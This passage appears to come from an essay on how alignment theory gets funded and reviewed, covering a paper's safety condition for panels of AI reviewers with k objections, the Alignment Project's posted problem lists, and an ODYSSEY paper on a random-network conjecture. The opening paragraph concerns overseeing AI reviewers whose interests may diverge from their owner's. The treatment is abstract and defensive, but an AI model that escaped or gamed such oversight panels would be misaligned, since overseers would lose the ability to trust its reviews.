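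The paper proves in general that if the rule allows k objections, the panel is safe exactly when the owner's interests are still covered after removing any k reviewers. "Covered" means that the owner's gain is a sum of non-negative multiples of the remaining reviewers' gains, plus a term that no possible action can make negative. Checking this condition seems to require knowing the AI reviewers' interests, and finding those out is a large part of the alignment problem. The paper's experiments with existing models may help with this. A summary that told readers how much they help would be more useful than another confirmation that the proof is right.

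### Posting the problems first

A journal receives a paper after its author has chosen the problem. Funders can intervene earlier by publishing a list of problems and paying people to work on them. The UK AI Security Institute does this through the Alignment Project, a fund launched in 2025. The project's research agenda sorts open problems by discipline, including complexity theory, game theory and learning theory, so that specialists with no background in alignment can find questions that suit their skills. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, advises the journal.

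A list lets someone who has the problem, or has at least thought about it, judge relevance. Reviewers then have the easier job of checking whether the theorem solves the problem as posted. For example, a hospital could ask for a guarantee, accurate to within five percentage points, of the sepsis model's error rate after the hospital replaces its analysers. Any reviewer could see that a bound of 245% fails, and the theorist would probably have seen it before spending months on the inequality.

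One ODYSSEY paper shows how a posted problem can make an easy result useful. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had publicly conjectured, roughly, that when an otherwise random-looking system has a very unlikely property, there is a short explanation for it. The paper worked out which neural networks behave like random functions and proposed a version of the conjecture for them. Its reviewer described the mathematics as a fairly straightforward extension of known results but still found it useful, which a reviewer might not have done without the conjecture.

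Lists of problems have their own biases. People can post only the problems they know how to state, so important questions that are still vague may be left out, much as Akerlof says of soft topics in economics. Theorists can also solve an easier version of a listed problem under the same name, as Kirk warned in 2008. If whoever writes the list misunderstands a problem, a whole group of researchers may spend years on the wrong theorems, whereas researchers who choose their own problems at least make different mistakes. A funder can limit the damage by explaining why it wants each answer and how it would use it, and by paying for good arguments that a problem doesn't belong on the list.
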